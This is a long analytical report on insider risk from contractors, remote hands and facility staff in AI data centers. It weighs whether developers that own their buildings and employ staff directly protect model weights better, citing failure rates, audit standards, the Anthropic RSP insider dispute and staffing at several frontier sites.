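# Contract technicians, remote hands and facility staff as insiders in AI data centers

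## The people who work in a GPU hall and who employs them

An AI data center is a building or campus full of the specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, called accelerators, and the room where racks of them run is the GPU hall. Transformers, batteries and generators around the hall power it, pumps and chillers cool it, and optical fiber connects its thousands of machines. Software handles most of the daily management remotely, but when a part breaks, someone has to go to the rack.

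A person working in a GPU hall often works for someone other than the AI developer whose model is on the machines. The operator, the company that runs the data center day to day, may be a separate firm, and it usually hires some of its labor from outside. *People risks for users*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), says that operators often have few of their own staff on site, where they are joined by clients' engineers and outside guards, cleaners and maintenance workers. This report counts all of these people as insiders, meaning anyone with authorized access to a site, system or information who could misuse it, whoever employs them. NPSA uses the word only for people who misuse their access or intend to, but it also includes contractors, suppliers and customers.

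A developer worried about insiders might want to own the building and hire its staff directly. How much that would help depends on what these workers can reach, how many firms employ them, and how often they have to work on the machines.

### Who goes into the hall

Operators do not usually publish how long each kind of worker spends alone with the equipment, so the durations below are estimates based on what each job involves.

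Hardware technicians have the deepest access. They open servers and reseat parts (pull them out and push them back in) or swap them for new ones. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's automated repair system, reports that a single AI server has over 100 parts that a technician can replace on site, from accelerators and memory to network cards and cables. A reseat takes minutes, while a large swap may take an hour or more. Technicians probably do small jobs alone. The company that owns the servers usually employs these technicians or hires them through a staffing agency.

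Remote hands are the equivalent in colocation, where a customer rents space, power and cooling in someone else's data center for its own machines. They work for the data center's operator and, at the customer's request, restart a server, read an error light, move a cable or change a drive. Most visits are short, but one person may serve several customers in a shift. A September 2026 Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Hindustan Times, describes a Digital Realty site in Ashburn, Virginia, where competitors' machines run side by side in cages without company names.

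Cabling crews rarely need to open a server. They work on the fiber, patch panels and transceivers (small plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back), which gives them physical access to the links that carry traffic between machines. During the build phase, specialist contractors may spend weeks in a hall laying cable, which the operator's own technicians or an on-call contractor then maintain. One worker in Ashburn was inside a cage checking a cable that connects two customers' operations. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* that Baidu's data center network has several million transceivers.

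Power and cooling engineers spend most of their time outside the hall, with the transformers, air handlers and rooftop condensers, although liquid cooling brings their pipes into the racks. One lead engineer in Ashburn walks 30,000 steps a day, smelling for burning equipment and feeling tubes for cracks. An engineer on these rounds can be alone for hours, including at night. These engineers have little reason to handle data, but they can shut down the whole hall. The operator or the building's owner usually employs them directly, and generator and chiller manufacturers send their own staff for major service.

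Guards seldom touch a machine, but they hold keys or badges for most doors, patrol when the building is nearly empty, and run the entry desk, where they record who comes in. Ashburn's guards are contract staff, which seems to be common.

Manufacturers' field engineers also work in GPU halls. Lenovo's *Rear H100/H200 GPU replacement (trained technician only)* reserves replacing the NVIDIA accelerators in one of its servers for technicians certified by Lenovo's service arm. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* gives replacement procedures for power supplies, power-shelf modules and cache drives but not for accelerators, which suggests that NVIDIA or a partner replaces those. A field engineer may therefore spend longer at an open machine than anyone else, and does so with the manufacturer's own tools. Customers often have to wait for a field engineer. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that the outside servicing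 schedule was the main limit on repair time in a cluster of newly released accelerators.

Cleaners go almost everywhere in a GPU hall but do not open the equipment. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) notes that dust in an optical path can interrupt a link, so operators cannot simply keep cleaners out. Cleaners tend to work for outside firms at quiet hours, and one can easily be the only person in an aisle for most of a shift.

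Disposal firms may never enter the hall. They collect failed drives, boards and retired servers from a loading dock and keep them off site, unsupervised, for days or weeks. Builders, who work for a general contractor's many subcontractors, are the largest and most temporary group. A campus usually grows hall by hall, so construction goes on beside machines that are already running. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a Meta network that joins several buildings into one cluster and lets the company add buildings over time. If the fence holds, builders can't reach the live machines, but they install the conduits, pipes and power lines of the next hall long before anyone treats it as sensitive.

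### Four ways to hold a building

Which of these people a developer employs depends partly on how it gets its computing power. Four arrangements are common, though they overlap.

| Form | Who owns the building | Who owns the machines | Who usually works at the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-owned | The developer | The developer | Its own technicians, agency staff, manufacturers' engineers |
| Leased shell | A landlord, who hands over a bare or partly fitted building | The developer | Much the same, with the landlord's crews on the structure and grounds |
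| Colocation | The operator or its landlord | The developer | The operator's remote hands, the developer's visiting staff, manufacturers' engineers |
| Cloud | The cloud company or its landlord | The cloud company | The cloud company's technicians and contractors; the developer's staff normally stay outside |

One company can use several forms at once. Meta designs its own clusters and also appears among Digital Realty's tenants, alongside Oracle and IBM.

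Each subcontract puts another employer between the developer and the worker. Suppose a developer rents machines from Oracle's cloud, and Oracle keeps them in space it leases from Digital Realty. The developer has a contract only with Oracle. A technician from Oracle or one of its agencies opens the servers, Digital Realty's engineers look after the cooling, a security company supplies the guards, and the server maker sends someone, perhaps from a subcontractor of its own, when an accelerator fails. The developer may have no right to see how any of these workers were hired.

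These layers exist partly to save money, but also because each firm has knowledge that the others lack. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 63 servers in South Korea that SKT, Upstage, Lablup, NVIDIA's local arm and the storage firm VAST Data monitored together. Together they traced a storage bottleneck that appeared only at about 60 servers, and Lablup argues that no single team could have isolated it. Remote monitoring differs from working at the rack, but a developer working without the other four companies would still have had to replace their knowledge.

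Data centers have few permanent employees for their size. The Journal's report puts the number between a few dozen and a few hundred per data center, depending on the facility. The million-square-foot Ashburn site employs about 50 people, but up to 120 may be there at once, in which case at least 70 of them work for somebody else. Ashburn is an ordinary multi-tenant site, and a campus devoted to AI may look different, but Ashburn's ratio is a reason not to treat a payroll as a list of who is inside.

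### How often the machines need a person

An example campus of 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, would have 12,500 servers. Each server has over 100 replaceable parts, so the campus would have well over a million parts that somebody might have to touch. This size is realistic, since *MCCL* (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta among the companies racing to deploy single training clusters above 100,000 accelerators.

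Most public failure figures come from training runs, where one broken server can stop the whole job and so gets counted. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, or at least 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day. On a later run with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day and attributed 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The GPUs' own memory was the largest cause, at 22.9%, while devices on the internal PCIe connections caused 18.0% and switches and cables caused 5.3%.

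Failure rates vary between fleets. Lablup logged 17 failure events in 55 days on its 504 GPUs, some of which were only slowdowns. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many cases that needed the vendor. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a company-owned cluster of thousands of GPUs whose engineers cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that network cards at one very large operator failed at 0.2 to 0.9 per 1,000 servers a month after engineers fixed two early problems. Scaled to the example campus, these rates are as follows.

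| Source | What the source gives | On 12,500 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 29 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 18 minutes | 80 a day |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 events in 55 days | 61 a day |
| IBM, in *ReviveMoE* | 2 to 5% a month | 8 to 21 a day, if the percentage refers to servers |
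| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | 0.1% a day, after 2% at first | 13 a day, after 250 at first, on the same reading |
| *From ASIC to Fleet*, network cards only | 0.2 to 0.9 per 1,000 servers a month | 3 to 11 a month |

The two Meta figures are inconsistent, because the first would mean a failure every 50 minutes at this size. A younger fleet or a broader count of failures might explain the difference. Lablup's number is based on 17 events, so it deserves little weight by itself.

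None of these figures is a count of visits, and software clears many faults without one. In Lablup's cluster, the prescribed response to the most common accelerator errors was a reset or a reboot. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) records 58 incidents over a year with 128 second-hand GPUs, and only 8 of those incidents needed a replacement part (five processors, two network cards and one GPU). When a technician is needed, the job is often just to reseat a part. At the operator in *From ASIC to Fleet*, reseating fixed the fault 63% of the time for the company's own network card and 39% for a vendor's, and technicians ended up replacing the card in only 2.9% and 6.7% of repair events, respectively. A reseat still matters for security, because the technician has the machine open either way.

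Some faults take several visits. The *BlueLM* engineers found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and began leaving them out of large runs. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators withheld a server from a job. Hands-on work is therefore concentrated on a minority of bad machines.

Optics and cables add work that interruption counts largely miss. *MCCL* repeats an estimate that if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, the first failure among 100,000 GPUs would come in less than half an hour. The five-year lifetime is assumed rather than measured. Transceivers seem more reliable than that. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports hard failures once in millions of hours and brief dropouts, called flaps, once in hundreds of thousands. Networks also increasingly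 survive such faults. In the four training clusters of *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026), very few of the many network failures stopped or noticeably slowed a job, though someone still has to replace a dead transceiver.

Better prediction reduces optical faults. Su and colleagues report that an AI system at Baidu cut them by more than 60% over ten weeks. Better design may reduce them further. By Meta's figures, optics built into the same package as the chip go about five times longer between link failures than plug-in modules. But technicians can't replace built-in optics in the field, so each failure means removing a larger piece of equipment.

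There is less public data on power parts. Meta's table of interruption causes does not list power supplies separately, and cooling accounts for 2 of the 678 interruptions. I expect this is due more to redundancy than to reliability. A server with a spare power supply keeps running even before anyone replaces the failed one.

Based on the better-supported rates, ten to twenty hands-on server repairs a day seems a fair guess for the example campus once it has settled down. About 22 of Meta's 29 interruptions a day are from hardware, and resets clear some of those. The IBM and *BlueLM* rates are similar. Cable, transceiver and power work would add to the total, and the repair rate would be much higher in the first months. The guess also depends on the fleet. Meta's worst component was accelerator memory, but *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) found memory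 over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware in a large research system.

### One replacement, from alert to disposal

Suppose an accelerator on the campus begins to return memory errors. Monitoring software takes its server offline, and a spare takes over its share of the work. Automated repair comes first because it is quick. *AIReSim*, a simulator of cluster failures (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), uses illustrative values of 30 minutes for an automated repair and three days for a manual one. If the fault persists, the server goes through many hours of stress tests.

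Software then picks the suspect part. In the Google system that Wen and colleagues describe, each type of part has a fixed repair plan. For a faulty processor, the plan is to reseat it, then swap it, then swap the motherboard. The system diagnosed 93.9% of cases automatically on H100 servers, and expert technicians took the cases that went through too many rounds. So the technician does not usually choose which machine to open. The repair order waits for a free technician, and at Google that wait is longer than the tests.

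Removing an accelerator is a substantial job. For one H100 server, Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* calls for a trained technician, a second person, and a lifting device that can bear 181 kilograms. Someone must first shut the server down and unplug every external cable. The second person is needed because of the weight and may well work for the same firm as the technician. The tools that NVIDIA recommends for servicing its H100 and H200 systems include a laptop, a USB key with tools and drivers, another with the operating system, and a cart with a screen and keyboard, so it is normal for a visiting technician to have a laptop and USB storage beside an open server.

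Once the new part is in place, the server repeats its tests. It returns to service if it passes and goes back to the technician if it fails.

If the old accelerator is under warranty, it normally goes back to the manufacturer, and Lenovo's instructions for the board that carries the GPUs cover packing it for shipping. Manufacturers or their agents inspect returned parts, and Baidu feeds the inspection reports into its fault-prediction system. A part that nobody wants back goes to a disposal firm. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the card should hold little data when it leaves. Cache drives keep their data, so the operator has to encrypt, erase or destroy them before they leave the building. A technician, a manufacturer's engineer, a guard, a courier and a recycler may each have had physical access to the part or its server, and they may work for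 five different companies.

### What an insider could want

The most valuable thing in the hall is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that weights are easier to defend than most things so valuable. They run to terabytes, which makes them impossible to memorize or pass on in conversation and hard to move covertly. A technician who wanted them would need a way to get that much data out, or would have to help someone who had one.

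Sabotage requires less, because most large training runs need every server healthy at the same time. According to Salpekar and colleagues, one failure can stall a run on 100,000 GPUs for up to 10 minutes. Sabotage would also be hard to tell from the dozens of accidental faults the hall has each day. In the 32,000-GPU run, numerical errors, including silent data corruption, caused 37 interruptions. Engineers took several hours to several days to trace each one, and all 37 came from seven servers. IAPS also worries that someone could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, so builders and suppliers are a concern too.

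The most obvious motive is to steal hardware. An accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and some legitimately leave the building every week as returned parts.

The usual benchmark for defenses against such people comes from RAND (2024), an American research organization that interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and defined five Security Levels. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet the SL2 benchmark, with guards on the doors and a log of visitors, without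 specifically protecting against a technician with a valid badge. SL3 adds an insider threat program and routine sweeps for unauthorized devices. SL4 bans devices near the weights. SL5, which RAND judged unattainable in 2024, requires supervised access for everyone, including the developer's own staff, cleaners and visiting engineers.

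## The case for owning the building and employing its staff

A developer that rents its computing power lets other companies decide who can physically access the machines. If the developer owns and runs the building and employs its staff, it makes those decisions itself and can change them overnight without renegotiating a contract.

The argument rests mostly on incentives and doesn't require employees to be more honest than contractors. If an operator's technician helps steal a developer's weights, the operator may lose that customer and some of its reputation, while the developer loses exclusive control of its model. So the developer has more reason to accept slow repairs, higher wages and awkward rules, which an operator competing on price would struggle to justify to its other customers.

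### What an owner can decide alone

An owner decides, within the limits of employment law, how thoroughly to vet technicians before their first shift, and can repeat the checks throughout their employment. It can pay enough that people stay for years, which gives supervisors time to notice when someone changes. It can also remove a technician it has doubts about from the data hall the same day. A colocation tenant has this control only over its own visiting staff. If it complains about one of the operator's technicians, a good operator will probably send someone else, but the first technician may keep working in the next aisle.

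The owner can also shorten the chain of employers that a tenant has to accept. Operators can easily add a layer to that chain. For example, Hemmersbach's *Set up, scale and operate your Data Centers worldwide* advertises thousands of technicians and local crews that a data center can call in on demand for installation, maintenance and repairs. An owner can forbid its suppliers to subcontract, or put the guards and cleaners on its own payroll. A tenant can ask for the same, but the operator would have to change the staffing of a shared building to satisfy one customer.

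Control over layout may be the most valuable of these powers, because it keeps people out of the hall without anyone having to judge their character. In a building for a single user, the pumps, valves and power equipment can sit along corridors with their own entrances, so that an engineer on rounds rarely walks among the servers. Deliveries can stop at the dock. Technicians can carry a faulty board to a repair room, where the manufacturer's engineer can work on it without entering the hall. Some repairs still have to be done in the hall, such as those to liquid cooling inside the racks or to assemblies too heavy to carry out. A colocation tenant, by contrast, moves into rooms that the operator planned for many customers. It can fit out its own cage, but the cooling and fiber around the cage may also serve the neighbors, and the people who maintain them need access.

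An owner also has the badge log, the camera footage and the repair queue, and can compare them. This should reveal a technician who opens a server when the software has issued no repair order for it. In colocation, the operator usually has the door records and the footage, while the tenant has the logs from its machines. Comparing them requires both companies to cooperate, and the operator may be investigating its own staff.

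Finally, an owner can turn a visitor away. If it accepts the idle machines, it can leave a broken server switched off until people it trusts are on shift, or make a manufacturer's engineer wait a week. A colocation tenant can usually decline routine work in its own cage, but it can't expect to keep the operator out during a coolant leak or an electrical fault, and the operator will normally decide what counts as an emergency.

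| Power | Developer that owns and runs the site | Colocation tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and dismiss staff | Sets the checks and can remove anyone | Controls its own visitors and asks the operator about everyone else |
| Limit subcontracting | Signs the service contracts itself | Depends on the operator's contracts unless its own agreement restricts them |
| Exclude other customers | Can keep the whole site to itself | Shares the building, often without knowing with whom |
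| Plan the rooms | Can route most trades around the hall | Can fit out its own cage or suite |
| Hold badge records and footage | Has both and decides how long to keep them | Gets what its contract provides for |
| Refuse a visit | Can refuse, and bears the downtime | Can refuse routine work, but rarely an emergency entry |

A tenant can negotiate for some of the rights in the left-hand column. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies that build and run data centers, recommends that owners, operators, cloud providers and tenants settle in their contracts who approves access, who escalates an incident and who preserves the evidence. It also recommends keeping the right to obtain information and to suspend access. This advice would be unnecessary if tenants had these rights by default. The paper discusses tenants mainly as customers whom the operator should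 screen for export-control risks.

Colocation agreements are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know how often tenants get terms such as named technicians, a feed of badge data and a veto over subcontractors. Size probably matters a great deal. A developer that takes a whole building for many years may be able to insist on all three, which would give it most of the control that a developer in a leased shell has. A company renting a few cages is likely to get the standard terms, and a cloud customer is in a weaker position than either.

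### Who else is in the building

In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an article on the national security site Lawfare, Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that colocation is dangerous because spies don't need a complex hack if they can rent space in the same building as their target, plant a device nearby or alter the hardware. Shah is a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman is a law student who previously built AI tools for federal agencies. By their figures, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. Landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are, which is consistent with the unmarked cages in Ashburn.

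Shah and Feldman's second point is that servers in these buildings are swapped constantly, often by short-term local contractors doing routine maintenance, and that a technician with regular access could get past keycards, cameras and access logs to substitute an altered part. The claim is plausible, and companies like Hemmersbach sell this kind of labor, but Shah and Feldman don't give figures for how many swaps contractors make or how long those contractors stay. Individual servers are also opened much less often than "constantly" suggests. At ten to twenty hands-on repairs a day, the example campus would have somebody at an open machine at most hours, yet the average server would be opened only about once every two to three years. An attacker who wanted a particular server would have to wait for it to fail or find a reason to open it without a repair order.

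The neighbor is a stronger argument for ownership than the short-term contractor. Owning the site removes the neighbor completely, along with shared cooling and management systems, in which Shah and Feldman say flaws routinely surface. It does nothing about short-term contractors unless the owner stops hiring them.

An American company seems unlikely to train its best model inches from a Chinese tenant, because the largest training runs fill whole halls or buildings. Sharing space is more plausible at the smaller sites where developers run copies of finished models close to their users, and those copies contain the same weights. Shah and Feldman think the problem is worst abroad, where demand for space far exceeds supply and American regulators have no jurisdiction. Vacancies have been near zero for three years, so tenants take whatever space they can get and can't make many demands about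 technicians.

A tenant also cannot count on regulators to make the demands for it. A January 2025 US rule would have required data centers to keep model weights on servers separate from those holding other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved a draft measure restricting Chinese equipment in American data centers.

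### What an audit report tells a tenant

Tenants can't inspect the operator's staff files, so they usually rely on an auditor. The two most common documents are a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Certification bodies issue three-year certificates to companies that meet it and carry out lighter audits during that time.

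A Type 2 report gives the tenant the operator's description of the site, the tests the auditor ran and any exceptions it found. The tests can cover things a tenant could not learn from a tour. For example, the auditor might sample new hires to see whether they had the background checks that the operator's own policy requires, or sample people who left to see how quickly their badges stopped working.

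But the operator writes the policy, and the auditor mostly tests whether the operator followed it. An operator can get a clean report whether it searches criminal records once, at hiring, or interviews its technicians every year. The report normally doesn't list who entered a given cage or how long each person was alone there. The operator may also leave a subcontractor's own controls out of the report, under what auditors call the carve-out method, so a tenant has to check whether the report covers the guard company or the staffing agency. The testing period is also over by the time the tenant reads the report.

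An ISO 27001 certificate by itself often lists little more than the sites and services it covers. The standard's reference controls include staff screening and physical entry control, but the certified company decides which controls it needs based on its own risk assessment. A tenant that wants to see those choices has to ask for a separate document, the statement of applicability.

These standards also predate the problem. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well for ordinary data centers but were not designed for AI training. They don't treat model weights or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as a special class of critical data, and they have no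 common vocabulary for events such as weight theft or sabotage of a training run. Outside classified environments, data center standards rarely require enough protection against someone intercepting the signals that equipment emits.

The analysis deals with sites that have a single owner and a single tenant, so it is hard to use as evidence for either side. An owner faces the same gaps and would have to write its own rules to fill them, but it can do so without asking anyone. A tenant with a better rule has to persuade the operator to adopt it and include it in the audit's scope before an auditor will test it.

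### Anthropic's weights in other companies' data centers

The most detailed public dispute about rented buildings concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The RSP is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, described safeguards called ASL-3, under which Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The policy listed criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees among the attackers in scope, but it excluded "sophisticated insiders".

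In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment. His premise was that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so copies of the weights must be in many of their ordinary data centers. Anthropic probably can't view the camera feeds there, and probably has no entry logs that the host couldn't alter. Even with both, it would have trouble confirming that the machines were where the host said they were. A senior executive at one of the three could therefore give an espionage team nearly unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract them without much difficulty.

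He didn't think this was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had promised one thing in writing and was doing another, though he didn't call its choice especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. When Habryka asked whether this covered a host acting with its executives' approval, Clinton pointed to the May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies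 have teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve such a theft. Another critic of the post said the theft would be a felony and would damage Microsoft far more than it would benefit it. Habryka cited Volkswagen, whose staff cheated on emissions tests for what he considered a smaller gain.

Much of the dispute was then about the word "insider." Habryka and the people he had asked took it to mean an Anthropic employee or, at most, an Anthropic contractor. Karnofsky took it to include people at partner companies with authorized access. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one with persistent access, or the ability to request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights." Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from Anthropic's promise, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people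 at the partners had authorized access to weights. Habryka objected that a thief doesn't need authorization. Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he didn't know why the policy referred to systems that process them.

A contract technician at a cloud company can open a server that processes weights but isn't authorized to access the weights. Read literally, the definition could make that technician a sophisticated insider, whom Anthropic did not promise to stop. On Karnofsky's reading, the promise covers the technician. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said the judgment wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners.

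One commenter defended cloud providers by pointing out that Amazon built its Nitro servers so that no Amazon employee can reach customer data, and that the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centers would still need to do. If the commenter is right, who owns the building matters much less.

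Neither side could settle the matter in public, because Clinton and Karnofsky relied on arrangements that Anthropic can't disclose, and Habryka inferred what those arrangements probably were. His scenario also needs an executive to give the order, which makes the host company the adversary. Owning the building helps against that threat, because a developer can't dismiss or watch its landlord. A lone technician acting against the host's wishes is a different threat, which a developer that owns its building also faces.

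Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest passage on insiders is a recommendation that, once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to do much toward a catastrophe. This would probably mean controls on employees and contractors, including the CEO. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, log all critical AI development work, and have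 AI search the logs for threats, including concerning behavior by insiders. Those logs would probably not record what a technician does at a partner's rack.

The policy's changelog also explains the May 2025 exclusion. Anthropic argued that relatively few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so leaving them out did not much affect the risk. Because that argument is about employees, it is weaker if the excluded group includes staff at three cloud companies. Anthropic kept the ambiguous wording in its February 2026 risk report, which again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights.

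Anthropic's August 2026 risk report kept sophisticated insiders out of scope. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop them. Anthropic expects protection to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. None of the ten security controls it lists, such as limits on outgoing data and two-party approval for access to weights, governs who may enter a data center.

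A developer's acknowledgment that using many providers is a growing weakness is good evidence for ownership. But the statement about frontier developers includes Google, which owns many of its data centers, so ownership has evidently not been enough.

### Whether the owner uses its powers

This case assumes that the owner employs the building's staff directly. If a developer buys a campus but hands it to a facilities company and contracts out security and cleaning, the chain of employers will be as long as it was in Ashburn. The labs' own sites may well work this way. A young developer would also be taking over work that Amazon and Google have done for years, and might do it worse at first.

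Using any of these powers is a daily burden, while the theft it prevents may never have happened. Refusing visits leaves expensive machines idle, and camera footage helps only if somebody looks at it. Companies under pressure tend to leave this kind of work to the supplier, and Anthropic has done so with the outside workers who provide feedback for training its models. According to ai.rud.is, only the vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people who did this work between May 2025 and April 2026. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw in a collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including the then new Mythos Preview. They did not reach any weights, and these workers don't go near a GPU hall, but Anthropic, as the customer, could presumably have insisted on doing its own vetting.

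An owner can tighten its hiring rules or start reading the badge log at any time, but it has to plan the service corridors and the repair room before construction begins. A developer that leaves them out to open a hall sooner will have trouble adding them once the racks are running.

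## The case that ownership leaves the same contractors in the hall

The case against ownership is that a developer, however well it plans its service corridors, will hire the same companies to work in them as a landlord would. Guard companies, electrical contractors and chiller mechanics sell to data centers throughout a region and recruit from the same local workers. A guard can spend one year at a colocation site and the next at a developer's own campus, with the same training and roughly the same pay. A developer that needs a few hundred permanent workers has little reason to start its own security or elevator repair company, so it signs service contracts, much as its landlord did.

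A developer that owns its data center would spend more on guards than a landlord would, because a stolen model hurts the developer more. It would still spend less than the public might want. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest in security because they don't bear all the harm from a breach, which extends to national security and competitors.

Whether owners really hire this way is partly a factual question, and filings, leases and job advertisements from 2026 answer some of it.

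### How xAI staffs a campus it owns

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a good test because it owns its site in Memphis, Tennessee, and recruits for it openly. The company is now a subsidiary of SpaceX and also goes by SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large data centers, lists it as the owner of Colossus 2, which is either the largest or the second-largest AI data center known. Epoch's data table gives the site 1,246 megawatts (MW), while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives it 946 MW and puts Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first.

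xAI recruits its own staff for the jobs with the deepest access. In xAI's *Fiber Technician* (2026) and xAI's *Associate Data Center Operations Technician* (2026) the company advertised for people to look after its cabling and its halls, and xAI's *Facilities Operations Lead* describes a team for power and cooling. This counts against the view that ownership changes nothing, since a colocation tenant would depend on the operator's staff for much of this work.

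The company buys many other services from outside. xAI's *Facilities Specialist (Data Center)* (2026), an advertisement from August, describes a job managing contracts for cleaning, elevators, waste, pest control, landscaping and repairs. The new hire would collect competing bids, prevent cost overruns, help vendors with badges and confidentiality agreements, and check with the purchasing department that vendors are "approved, vetted, and insured". Purchasing departments normally vet companies, so this is weak evidence that anyone at xAI checks the individual cleaner. A landlord would also seek competing bids, and a guard or cleaning firm that wins on price has little money left for better wages.

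It is less clear who employs the guards. xAI's *Security Specialist* describes an employee who responds to incidents "in concert with site security guards" and periodically inspects the equipment and personnel in the data hall. xAI seems to treat the guards as separate from its own security staff, which suggests that a contractor employs them but doesn't prove it. The inspections are a benefit of ownership, because xAI can send its own employee into the hall to check on the others.

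Job advertisements show only which posts a company wants to fill, and xAI could be using agency technicians alongside its own. Still, the Memphis advertisements fit a middle position, in which the owner employs the people who open servers and contracts out most of the other jobs in the hall.

### Who runs the other frontier sites

Epoch lists Meta as the owner of Prometheus, a 676 MW site in Ohio. At Hyperion, Meta's larger campus in Louisiana, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own most of the venture that holds the buildings. Meta leases the buildings and manages the property, so it would have most of an owner's control over staff there without being the main owner. Conversely, some companies own a hall but let an agency staff it.

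Google has used a contractor to repair servers in a data center it owned, despite its long experience running them. In 2021 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a labor complaint over the suspension of Shannon Wait, who repaired servers at a Google data center in South Carolina but worked for Modis, a staffing company. Google may staff its data centers differently now.

OpenAI's best-known site, in Abilene, Texas, involves at least three companies. Crusoe, a data center developer, built the campus, Oracle supplies the computing power, and OpenAI uses it. Epoch lists Oracle as the owner, consistent with Epoch's usual practice of naming whoever owns the chips. A technician in Abilene could work for Oracle, Crusoe or a contractor to either, even though the project carries OpenAI's name.

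Anthropic has the widest range of arrangements. Its oldest large campus is New Carlisle, which Amazon owns. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it as an $11 billion campus built for Anthropic, where Amazon planned to have a million of its own Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025 and to add 23 buildings later. Anthropic has since begun a program called Anthropic Direct, which is a leasing arrangement despite its name. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the program from the company's October filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic's partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing power from them.

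Forlini reports commercial reasons for the program. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic and compete with it, so they could put their own needs first or learn about its business from its orders. A dedicated site deals with that problem and removes other tenants, but it doesn't put Anthropic's employees to work on the racks. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the first site of this kind opened in 2026, and the filing names the startup Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations. Fluidstack could employ the technicians and guards itself or hire another firm for either job.

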